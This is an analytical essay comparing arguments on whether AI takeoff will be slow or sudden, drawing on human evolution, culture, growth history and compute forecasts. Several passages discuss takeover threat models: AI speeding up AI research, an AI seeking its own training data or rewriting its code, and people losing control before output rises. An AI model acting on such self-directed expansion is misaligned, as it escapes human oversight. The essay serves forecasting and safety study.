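Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in one year. This definition also serves as a test of his forecast. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3%, close to the recent rate, it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth on record.

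In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists past doubling times. The doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years, and the next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Doublings have since slowed to 20 years or more. Each doubling took at least a quarter as long as the one before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 come close, because output doubled in that time but not in the 1,200 years before. The case doesn't strictly count, though, because output had doubled over a slightly earlier 1,200-year period. It is also a doubtful precedent for AI because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

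Steady progress in AI could still fail the test for a slow takeoff. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI might contribute almost nothing to the economy until shortly before it took over, so slow technical progress would appear as an abrupt rise in output. A reply to it works out when this would happen. Suppose AI can replace human workers one for one, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the total reached 2, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. A little growth in human output would make the rise from 1.01 to 2 a full doubling, so this takeoff just passes as slow.

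If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the total would double within a year once AI reached an eighth of human output, and there would have been little growth in the four years before that. The test therefore depends on how fast AI's contribution grows, even if that growth is perfectly smooth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly that output is an overrated measure of takeoff, because people could lose control of events before AI had much effect on the economy.

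### Whether apes missed an easy improvement

Ngo breaks Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's argument requires the answer to both to be yes. Ngo puts the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, and says that both figures are very rough.

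By a simple change, he explained later, he means one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could have brought about. That is far less time than separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills but seriously lack the skills that culture depends on, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations:

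| Why apes lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence that it matters most | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers aim for it |
| The skills would be useful, but selection did not directly favour them | 45% | The human jump is a poor guide, as Christiano says |
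| The skills are too complex to acquire without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | Important abilities could arrive quickly once others are in place |

The case that general intelligence had low usefulness rests partly on how faithfully animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. One commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow gradually.

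Evolution could plausibly have failed to select for cultural skills because culture takes more than one participant. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners may lie or fail to return the favour. But Ngo points out that animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is odd that they did not develop it the same way. Ngo still gives the most weight to the explanation that evolution didn't select for these skills, because he can imagine that deliberately breeding chimpanzees for a few thousand years would give them useful cultural skills.

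Ngo's credences imply that the main explanation is slightly less likely to be that evolution did not select for general intelligence than to be one of the other two. A reader pointed out that if the two questions are independent, Ngo's figures give Christiano only a 15% chance of being right on both, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many steps of argument, he was no longer confident that the dispute was about the right thing.

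### Whether developers would miss one too

If natural selection failed to find something simple, AI researchers might too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for apes.

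A late discovery might matter more in AI than in other technologies, because computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook the idea. If more computing power makes a good idea more valuable, an idea that would have brought a modest gain in one decade could bring a large jump in the next. Ngo leans tentatively towards this view for recent AI. The alternative is that computing power can substitute for good ideas, in which case its steady growth makes progress smoother.

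In his comments on Ngo's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the question about oversights missed the point because what matters is the target of selection, not the skill of the selector. Even if developers were as poor at searching as evolution, he would expect gradual progress so long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they were. As an analogy, he imagined studying physics for years, picking up a good deal of mathematics, and then learning abstract algebra very quickly because he needed it for relativity. His ability in algebra would jump without a similar jump in physics. The years without algebra would not be an oversight, because he had not been trying to learn it.

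Ngo replied that culture eventually increased fitness a great deal, so one could equally say that evolution was bad at increasing fitness. Shah asked whether a monkey with a slight gift for culture would have more children. If not, selection could not have favored that gift, and the long time culture took to appear is little evidence of how hard it was to build. Shah's question seems better because it asks about something selection could have acted on.

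Shah's answer relies on developers selecting for the right thing, but they cannot do so directly, so they train a system on something they can measure and hope that the system becomes useful. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by predicting text, and its wider skills were a by-product. Ngo uses the term "capabilities misspecification" for the general problem of training that produces abilities other than the ones developers wanted. It might happen because good feedback is expensive, or because nobody knows how to build the right training environment. Developers could then repeat evolution's pattern, with steady gains on the training measure and an occasional leap in something they value more.

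Developers can correct this in a way evolution could not, by comparing finished systems and investing in the ones that help people most. Christiano relies on this when he says that shifts within single projects do not add up to a shift across the field. Humans can also cover for an AI's weaknesses, as Ngo notes, so a system can earn money despite lopsided abilities that would kill an animal. The changing selection pressures argument therefore shows that the human jump need not reflect a jump in underlying ability, but it leaves open whether developers' measures, including sales, track the abilities that matter most for takeoff. A system's skill at AI research, for example, could improve faster than its value to most customers.

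### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano. He thinks chimpanzees are useless as engineers because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no animal's ancestors practised, but humans learned all three with brains that had evolved to solve other problems. Soares later made the same point about the Moon landings. Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a mind shaped by a chimpanzee's problems can produce one that generalizes far more widely, regardless of what selection favoured.

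This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers must build general ability one field at a time. But it leaves open how useful the intermediate minds would have been if selection had aimed at usefulness, which is what Christiano's argument is about. Yudkowsky concedes that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when developers pursue it directly.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano argues from ignorance. By his account, Christiano shows that evolution and AI development differ, then assumes smooth progress by default without describing the path AI would take. Yudkowsky also denies that a design with most of the ingredients of a successful one usually has a good part of its impact. He knows of no earlier company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its market value.

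Christiano answered that individual AI projects often improve suddenly but the best systems in the field rarely do, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected trillions of dollars of investment to have removed such opportunities by the time AI is close to transforming the world. Yudkowsky objected that this requires everyone to know where to invest, so that no team could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He cited the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear pile, who succeeded while most investment went elsewhere.

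Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and had trouble finding one. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing computer code, to earn under $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. He also expected regulation to keep AI from raising output much before the end, so he could win the output-doubling test for reasons unrelated to how minds improve. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicts extraordinary events at the end and almost nothing before then, which makes it hard to credit his view with past successes. The complaint seems fair, though a forecast that is hard to test early may still be true.

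### A smooth path can be short

Even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth, it could be very fast. Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them.

Suppose that chimpanzees could not have done 20% of those tasks even if selection had favoured that kind of work. Human brains have about three times as many synapses (connections between nerve cells) as chimpanzee brains, so tripling the size of an AI model might take it across the whole range. Developers normally increase training data in proportion to model size, so the training run would need about ten times as much compute. Davidson expected effective compute, which combines computing power with the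 quality of the algorithms, to grow at least fivefold a year by then and possibly 100-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 6 to 17 months, with no jump at any point.

His best guess for the gap was much larger, 10,000-fold, which would take two to six years to cross at the same rates. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his full range as tenfold to a billionfold. He favoured a larger gap because AI has different strengths from ours. An AI that remembers vast amounts of text and never tires might automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest, and ranking chimpanzees and humans on a single scale leaves this out. Overall, he gave about even odds that the takeoff would last less than three years, and only about a 6% chance that the trend would break substantially near human ability.

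The threefold figure also depends on the assumption that a chimpanzee-sized brain could do very little useful work even if it were built for it. If Christiano is right about the crow, AI could pass the 20% mark at a scale well below that of a chimpanzee's brain, and the remaining distance would be much more than threefold.

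## The case that culture caused the human jump and will not do so again

Christiano's argument explains why chimpanzees never built technology, but not what humans did that chimpanzees could not. Hanson's answer in *A History Of Foom* is culture, by which he means a strong ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably. He names it as the most immediate cause of faster human growth. Copying let useful habits build up without genetic change. Chimpanzees are good at culture by animal standards, but not good enough for it to keep growing. Hanson thinks ritual was clearly important, while language, cooking and friendly neighbouring bands helped but may not have been essential.

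On this view, an individual human brain need not be much better than an ape's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that culture and language came from several modest brain improvements, without any clear difference in architecture. Evidence of important architectural differences between humans and other primates could change his mind.

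Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, accepts that individual humans are more capable than chimpanzees. But he argues that the gap in understanding and technology is, in an important sense, "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", because a species can acquire cumulative culture only once.

Hanson also uses copying to predict who would gain from a breakthrough in AI. In Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes from a conversation with him, he says that a prehistoric group with a new innovation could sometimes gain a decisive advantage, because other groups could neither copy it nor benefit from it through trade. He thinks a single superintelligent AI is very unlikely to cause the next great rise in growth. A commenter on *How is this not a surface analogy?*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the 2008 debate, argued that even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, a human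 could not install a better cortical algorithm. That seems right, but it matters more for whether humans would share in the gains than for how fast the gains would come.

### Learning that died with the learner

Pope gives the most detailed version of the cultural explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that what other animals learn is lost when they die, but people teach part of what they know to the next generation, which therefore starts with better material to learn from.

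This explanation doesn't require any sudden improvement in the brain. Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly as they grew and as their algorithms got better, but that this made little difference while what each person learned was lost at death. Brains had been learning all along, and once enough of what they learned survived, people could build on it.

Pope supports this with a rough calculation. He starts from the roughly 1.26 billion updates a brain makes in a 20-year generation. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its lasting culture, which leaves the equivalent of 126,000 updates. Natural selection makes one update in the same 20 years, so he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

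The last step assumes that one generation of selection is worth one brain update. Pope suspects that a brain update is worth more, but he doesn't measure either. With the assumption made explicit, the calculation is

speed ratio = *U* × *p* / *v*

where *U* is the number of brain updates in a generation, *p* is the share of learning that persists, and *v* is the number of brain updates that one generation of selection is worth. Pope sets *v* to 1. The result changes a great deal with other values:

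| One generation of selection is worth | Speed ratio if 1 part in 10,000 persists | Speed ratio if 1 part in 1 million persists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 brain update | 126,000 | 1,260 |
| 100 brain updates | 1,260 | 13 |
| 10,000 brain updates | 13 | 0.13 |
| 1 million brain updates | 0.13 | 0.0013 |

There is no agreed way to measure *v*. One round of selection reflects the lives and deaths of a whole population, so it could be worth many updates in a single brain. In a textbook model, selection on new mutations alone adds at most about one bit of information per generation to a population's genes. Sex mixes genes, which can raise that limit to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. If each brain update gained one bit, culture would be only about 13 times faster than genetic evolution. That may understate culture's advantage, because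 Pope counts the learning of just one brain, and a population whose members learn different things has more to pass on.

Culture has clearly changed faster than genes in the 12,000 years since farming began, whatever the right value of *v*. But the estimate fits the timing poorly. *Homo sapiens* lived for some 288,000 years before farming. If culture had changed steadily at 126,000 times the speed of genetic change, it would have made more than a billion generations' worth of progress in that period, yet people still lived by hunting and gathering at the end of it. Either far less than one part in 10,000 of what people learned persisted for most of that time, or progress depended on something besides the amount of learning that persisted.

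### Why Pope thinks AI has no such reserve

Pope argues that AI developers could repeat the human jump only if they first wasted computing power the way evolution wasted learning. They would train millions of small models with slightly different designs, delete each one, and keep only a record of which designs did best. In practice, they use smaller models to choose the settings for one large training run, then put most of their computing power into that run. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, and Pope doubts that tuning the design took as much computing power in total as the final run. He also cites meta-learning experiments in which researchers removed most of the inner learning and lost little performance.

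Developers train each leading model from scratch, so they discard the work done in training earlier ones. But each model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier runs together used only about 11% as much computing power as the newest, so even reusing them perfectly would add little.

Pope says that to get a jump by the human mechanism, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner, give it about a billion times the optimizing power of the process outside it, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing useful about their own cars from the explosions.

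Pope still allows two routes to a fast takeoff. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. Or an AI could seek out training data that gave it new abilities, for example by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists. He admits that the second route resembles culture, because each round would learn from the results of the last. But he expects smaller jumps than culture gave humans, because neither route would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects narrower gains, because he thinks humans became general by gathering knowledge of more and more fields, and an AI would likewise need new data from each field it entered.

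Pope later described how training on self-made data can work, in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). A model makes many attempts at a task, a judge picks the better ones, and developers train the next model on those. The judge can be a person, another model or an automatic test. Developers can repeat the cycle for as long as the judge's scores track real quality. This works very well in chess, where the rules determine the winner, and in formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable judge of scientific theories or military strategies. Pope expects the scores in most fields to become less accurate until further rounds stop helping. His second route therefore depends on how many valuable fields have good judges, and human evolution provides little evidence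 about that.

### One-time gains

Yudkowsky considered a form of the cultural argument in his 2013 report, under the heading of one-time gains. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. The more we attribute the Moon landing to these two advantages, the less we can attribute it to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, an AI can't get the same benefit by crossing it again.

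Yudkowsky replies that brains and communication may each have been useless without the other, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggests that humans may be 1% of the way over the threshold rather than 99%. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer complete skills. He imagines thousands of Einsteins who can read one another's minds.

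The distance still to go may matter less than the first step, as he acknowledges. Suppose that what a society achieves depends on the largest amount of thinking it can pool, measured in lifetimes. These figures are one way of filling in his example:

| Population | Share of thinking that people can pool | Largest pool, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 (each person thinks alone) |
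| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

A thousand people who pool 1% of their thinking achieve more than 100 million who pool none. But population still matters, because 100 million people who pool 1% achieve far more than a thousand who pool everything. For the larger population, pooling the first 1% multiplies the result by a million, and going from 1% to 100% multiplies it by only another hundred. On these assumptions, culture has already produced its greatest gain. But a hundredfold gain would still be enormous, and AI developers could increase the number of copies as well as the share of thinking they pool.

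A second possible threshold is generality. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests there is room above the human level.

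Yudkowsky concludes that humans have probably crossed some large thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that none remain. Every gain is one-time in a sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions keep coming. He points to abilities that humans lack and an AI might have, such as expanding onto new hardware or rewriting its own code. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing like the human jump can happen again, but it doesn't show that any remaining threshold is close to present AI systems or that crossing it would bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

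The growth record suggests that accumulating knowledge led to more than one jump. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes hunting, farming and industry as successive modes of growth, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, adds that the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few centuries. Each change took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Neither change seems to have required a new kind of brain.

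*Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a 2008 post by Hanson, suggests that farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place, and industry when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. In both cases, gradual accumulation led to faster growth. Yudkowsky similarly asks why the printing press and the industrial revolution brought such large gains if speech had already carried humans over the only threshold that mattered. If Hanson is right, culture could first appear only once, but the growth of knowledge can cause repeated jumps, and AI could bring another. The causes he suggests also worked across whole economies, so they are poor precedents for one AI getting far ahead of all the others.

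### Whether the mechanism has to match

Mowshowitz asks why an inner learner would need a billion times the optimizing power of the outer process, when being better at the tasks that matter might be enough. He also thinks it makes no difference whether anyone creates the inner learner deliberately. He thinks Pope's two remaining routes closely resemble culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that seek training data to parents who choose what their children learn.

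Mowshowitz doesn't see why these routes should produce a smaller jump. He expects research to go orders of magnitude faster if an AI can do the work of a human researcher at machine speed and in many copies. Automating one role at a time would spread the change over years, but he doesn't think that would make it gradual by historical standards. Farming societies lasted for millennia before industry, and industrial societies for centuries before the information age, so a rise to superintelligence within a few years would continue the pattern. This is a fair point about speed, but Pope never denied that AI research could produce a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz would still have to show that we can learn something about that route from the human case that we couldn't learn by studying AI research directly.

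Pope argues that the human jump gives no reason to think learning systems generally tend to jump. Soares's inference works if the jump was nearly certain given such a tendency and very unlikely without one. But Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because culture made use of learning that evolution had wasted.

The logic is sound, but it requires great confidence in the cultural explanation. If culture and brains without any general tendency had only an even chance of producing so sharp a rise, the rise would favour the general tendency by up to two to one. Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine a world where civilization developed through steady gains over millions of years. He argues that people there would see less reason to fear a sudden jump from AI, so people in our world should see more. Pope replies that such a world is close to impossible and would overturn nearly all his models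 of how optimizing processes gain ability.

Mowshowitz agrees that if the jump was inevitable, the discussion should move to the mechanisms that made it so. By the end of the exchange, the disagreement is mostly about how well anyone understands those mechanisms.

### What animals already passed on

Jan Kulveit thinks nobody understands culture's role in the human jump well enough. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) objects to Pope's claim that animals could pass on nothing but genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams for later generations. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that many species have evolved ways of doing it. If doing more of it brings a huge gain, why did no species evolve to do so much sooner?

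Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform the same action. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey brain do this. He infers that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for learning by imitation, so a lack of capacity can't explain their lack of technology. This inference is doubtful because macaques, the monkeys in which neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons, are poor imitators. His wider point still holds for chimpanzees, which pass on skills but have no technology that keeps improving.

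Jacob Cannell replied that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. He thinks technology became possible when people passed on enough new knowledge to make up for what was lost when people died. A simple model supports this view. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and keeps a share *r* of what it inherited. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 if half survives and 100 if 99% survives. It grows without limit only if nothing is lost. Animals could therefore pass on quite a lot and still make no lasting progress, while a modest improvement in retention could have made a great difference.

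Kulveit thinks that explaining the jump by language changes Pope's argument. More teaching is a change of quantity, but symbolic language works more like a software upgrade. Old telephone wires could carry far more than voices, and modems let people use that capacity suddenly, without new wires. He adds that experimenters have taught apes sign language, which suggests to him that apes have some of the necessary brainpower already. (How far the apes got beyond single signs to anything like grammar is a matter of dispute.)

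He prefers to describe culture as a second evolutionary search that runs on brains. It began when people passed some ideas on to more than one new person each, on average. It then ran much faster than genetic evolution and led to the use of fire, trade and better ways to communicate. To show how abruptly it could have started, he imagines a spell only 128 bits long that makes anyone who repeats it 50% fitter. Every ancestor could have learned the spell, but it had no effect until someone came across it.

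There is no evidence that a real counterpart of the spell existed, and Kulveit doesn't claim that one did. The example shows that a cultural explanation can predict sudden jumps as easily as smooth progress. AI might have something similar to discover. Kulveit notes that one model can teach another by writing large amounts of ordinary text for it to train on, and that Eric Drexler, a researcher on AI and nanotechnology, has proposed formats better suited to machines. A commenter on Kulveit's post expects a sharp left turn when models can share what they learn more efficiently. That forecast assumes that the present method is very inefficient and that somebody will replace it all at once.

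Another commenter argued that culture makes the Moon landing weaker evidence of how far general intelligence reaches. The astronauts and engineers had trained intensively in skills that earlier people had accumulated, so the task was closer to their training than it looks. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between apes and astronauts. But people still had to discover those skills, which no earlier species had done.

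### A ready-made culture

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, accepts part of the cultural explanation but expects existing human culture to make an AI jump sharper. He agrees that AI systems won't jump ahead by building a culture, because developers already train them on the written record of ours. But he thinks humans also needed the right kind of brain, and that language models still lack an equivalent. Early *Homo sapiens* had such a brain but almost nothing to learn from. An AI with the right design would have centuries of science available from the start, so it could skip most of the time humans spent accumulating knowledge.

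This argument is strong if a single missing design separates today's models from general intelligence. Otherwise it is much weaker, because existing models have already benefited from human culture, and their abilities have grown with size and better training over several years. Ruthenis could reply that all this progress came from the wrong kind of system. The dispute would then depend on whether the human brain has an important new design or is mainly a larger ape brain.

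### What a model forgets between sessions

Kulveit also suspects that AI development wastes a lot of learning that could be recovered. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, or having it work something out, and then asking about it in a new chat window. A person would remember, but much of what deployed models work out is lost when the session ends, as an animal's learning was lost when it died.

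In a comment under Mowshowitz's response, Ruthenis argues that training doesn't solve the problem either. A person who proves a theorem can explain it to someone else, who can then use it without repeating the proof. Training a model on its own proof, he says, makes it more likely to repeat the same steps but doesn't give it the theorem as a fact it can use anywhere. He compares this to professors who guide students through an exercise and then erase the students' memory of the result. His evidence is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements that A is B often fails to infer that B is A.

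Other commenters thought he overstated the contrast with people. One had learned from reading about the reversal curse that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but expected not to remember who Mary Lee Pfeiffer was if asked a month later. Language models can easily make the reverse inference when the fact is in the session. In a further reply, a commenter granted that models usually discard what they deduce this way, but pointed out that developers can keep it by storing the text for later retrieval or training on it.

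The gain could be large, though far less than a factor of a billion. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and 100 million people each have it produce 10,000 tokens a day. In a year the model produces 365 trillion tokens, about 18 times as much text as it trained on. Most of that would be routine answers, repetition or mistakes. To keep the valuable remainder, the developer would need a way to identify it, and this is the same problem of judging quality that limits Pope's second route.

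AI models also lose less of what they learn than animals do. When a session ends, a model keeps everything it learned in training, and its successor can train on the same data and more, whereas a newborn animal starts learning almost from nothing. Developers can also save a little more of the work models do in sessions each year, which would make the gain gradual. A sudden gain would be more likely if models could hardly use their saved work until a new method let them build on nearly all of it.

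After developers began training models to reason at length before answering, a commenter on Pope's post asked whether very long chains of reasoning met Pope's conditions for a human-style jump. Another replied, largely in Pope's defence, that developers can train on the reasoning itself as well as on the final answer, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next. The second commenter expected developers to eventually have models reason in something other than human language, which could remove the first difference.

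Steven Byrnes raises a related problem that saving old sessions might not solve. Mowshowitz reports that Byrnes thinks language models in 2023 lacked autonomous learning, the ability to keep improving through their own activity without new lessons from anyone else. Humans have this ability, and so does AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

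## The case that researchers, not an automated search, will write the learning algorithm

Byrnes expects AI to gain this ability when researchers write a better learning algorithm. Many people who compare AI with human evolution instead expect developers to run an automated search and find a general learner inside the result. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that this second route is unlikely. If he is right, researchers will do the job that natural selection did, and we can learn little from the history of apes about what AI training will produce.

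### Three conditions

Byrnes's example is an AI that learns to play Pac-Man, where gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the trained network that chooses moves is the inner one. He thinks the comparison with evolution carries over to AGI only if AI development meets three conditions:

1. People write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
2. The search does most of the design work, so people can study the result without understanding how it learns.
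3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can work out new things without the outer one.

Humans meet the third condition because a person with a hard question doesn't have to wait for natural selection to produce cleverer descendants.

Byrnes argues only against all three conditions holding together. He thinks automated tuning of a few settings, such as the number of layers in a network, may well help to build AGI, but people would still have designed the algorithm. He also thinks an AGI will probably keep running its human-written learning algorithm while people use it, which would break the third condition. In his view, the brain's innate learning rules likewise keep changing what a person knows throughout life, and an adult without them would be like someone with amnesia. He therefore compares a genome to program code and a lifetime of learning to a training run.

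### What suits a search

His first argument is from precedent. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics and tested prototypes, rather than simulating thousands of generations of body plans and keeping the best flyers. Similarly, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

A commenter replied that machine learning differs from other engineering because it already relies on enormous automated searches. The commenter argued that the networks that gradient descent finds have improved massively, while the outer algorithms have changed very little. Byrnes partly agreed, but pointed out that researchers had made important changes to the outer algorithms, such as inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

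His better argument is that an automated search works best for an algorithm that takes little compute to run and is too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a great many details about the shape and colour of things like trucks. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so a search can't test many versions. The learning algorithm also works by a few general principles, such as that something seen once is likely to appear again, so people can hope to write it themselves.

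Evolution took billions of years to produce a species with technology, which may seem odd if the principles are so simple. Byrnes answers that a good learning algorithm also needs the right rewards, enough brain tissue and a culture full of ideas, which early humans lacked and AI developers already have. This answer is plausible, but the long wait would make just as much sense if the algorithm itself was hard to find.

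### A lifetime for every step

A search that closely imitated evolution would start every learner from scratch. Byrnes expects each run of an early AGI to take at least weeks or months, and wouldn't be surprised if it took more than a year. He finds it highly implausible that programmers would wait decades while a search made one small change at a time. They would inspect each run, work out what had gone wrong and fix the design themselves.

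Slow runs also limit how much a search can design. Suppose developers test 1,000 variants side by side and keep the best one. Choosing one of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, because log₂(1,000) is about 10. A ten-year project would then collect:

| Length of one run | Rounds in ten years | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 100 bits |
| One month | 120 | 1,200 bits |
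| One day | 3,650 | 36,500 bits |
| One minute | 5.3 million | 53 million bits |

Byrnes guesses that hundreds or low thousands of bits could specify how the regions of the human neocortex connect and how their settings differ. A search with month-long runs could therefore tune a brain-like design whose basic algorithm people had already written. He doubts that such a search could create a new learning algorithm that nobody understands, because that would take far more information.

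The table also shows how much his argument depends on the length of a run. A search could use small tasks that take a minute each, in the hope that the winning learning rule would also work on large ones. Researchers already do something similar when they test ideas on small models. His argument is much weaker if rules found this way transfer well.

Developers could also carry knowledge from one version to the next instead of starting over, which Byrnes thinks is sensible. But people would have to design the store of knowledge so that each new version could use it, and that would again make them the main designers.

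### Learners that start with knowledge

Byrnes says his case is weakest on another possibility, that a search might produce a system that begins with a broad understanding of the world and can extend it indefinitely by itself. GPT-3 had at least the broad understanding, and he sees two obstacles to extending it in this way.

The more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. Training a model to answer biology questions without a textbook rewards it for already knowing the answers. Even if developers let it read the textbook first, it still does better by knowing the subject beforehand. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so a brain has to learn.

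The other obstacle is that developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent already builds up knowledge by changing a network's weights, but the search would have to find a second method that builds up knowledge while the weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks developers would rather keep gradient descent running.

A commenter noted that GPT-3 could already read a 1,000-word article and answer questions about it, so in a sense gradient descent had produced a learner. The commenter also mentioned the trend towards models that handle longer texts, which has continued. GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at once, and by 2025 some models could take in several hundred thousand. But Byrnes doubts that a model can keep building new ideas on the ones it has just worked out. He thinks nobody could learn linear algebra without changing any synapses. Shah suggested that an AI could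 do it by writing to an external memory.

Byrnes also expects a learner found by search to run slowly. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices. If the learner needs to sort a list and its programmers don't know that, it has to sort by multiplying matrices, which takes far longer than ordinary sorting code. Byrnes hadn't measured the total slowdown but thinks it could be several orders of magnitude. A commenter, who hadn't measured it either, expected it to be well under tenfold for nearly any useful algorithm if developers choose a network design that suits their chips.

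### The Bitter Lesson and Clune's proposal

The most critical comment on Byrnes's post accused him of ignoring *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, reports that people who build leading language models now routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would automatically benefit from added computation. Chess programs built on hand-written knowledge lost to programs that relied on search, so hand-written learning rules might also lose to rules found by automated search.

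The comment also mentioned the computer scientist Jeff Clune, whose 2019 paper *AI-GAs* proposes a full alternative to hand design. Clune argues that learned solutions in machine learning tend to replace the ones people design, so he suggests building an "AI-generating algorithm" that searches for network architectures, learning rules and training environments together. A learner gains little from tasks it has already mastered, so the search has to keep generating harder environments. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one by one and later have to fit them together. He thinks either approach could reach general AI first. An AI-generating algorithm would be much closer to evolution than current AI training is, and it could involve discarding learners, which Pope says developers avoid.

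Byrnes interprets Sutton's lesson more narrowly, as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as that the queen is a valuable chess piece. He says every success in the essay is a learning algorithm that people wrote. His interpretation fits the essay well, since Sutton wants researchers to build in the methods for discovering things and leave out the discoveries. But the essay doesn't rule out using a search to find better methods.

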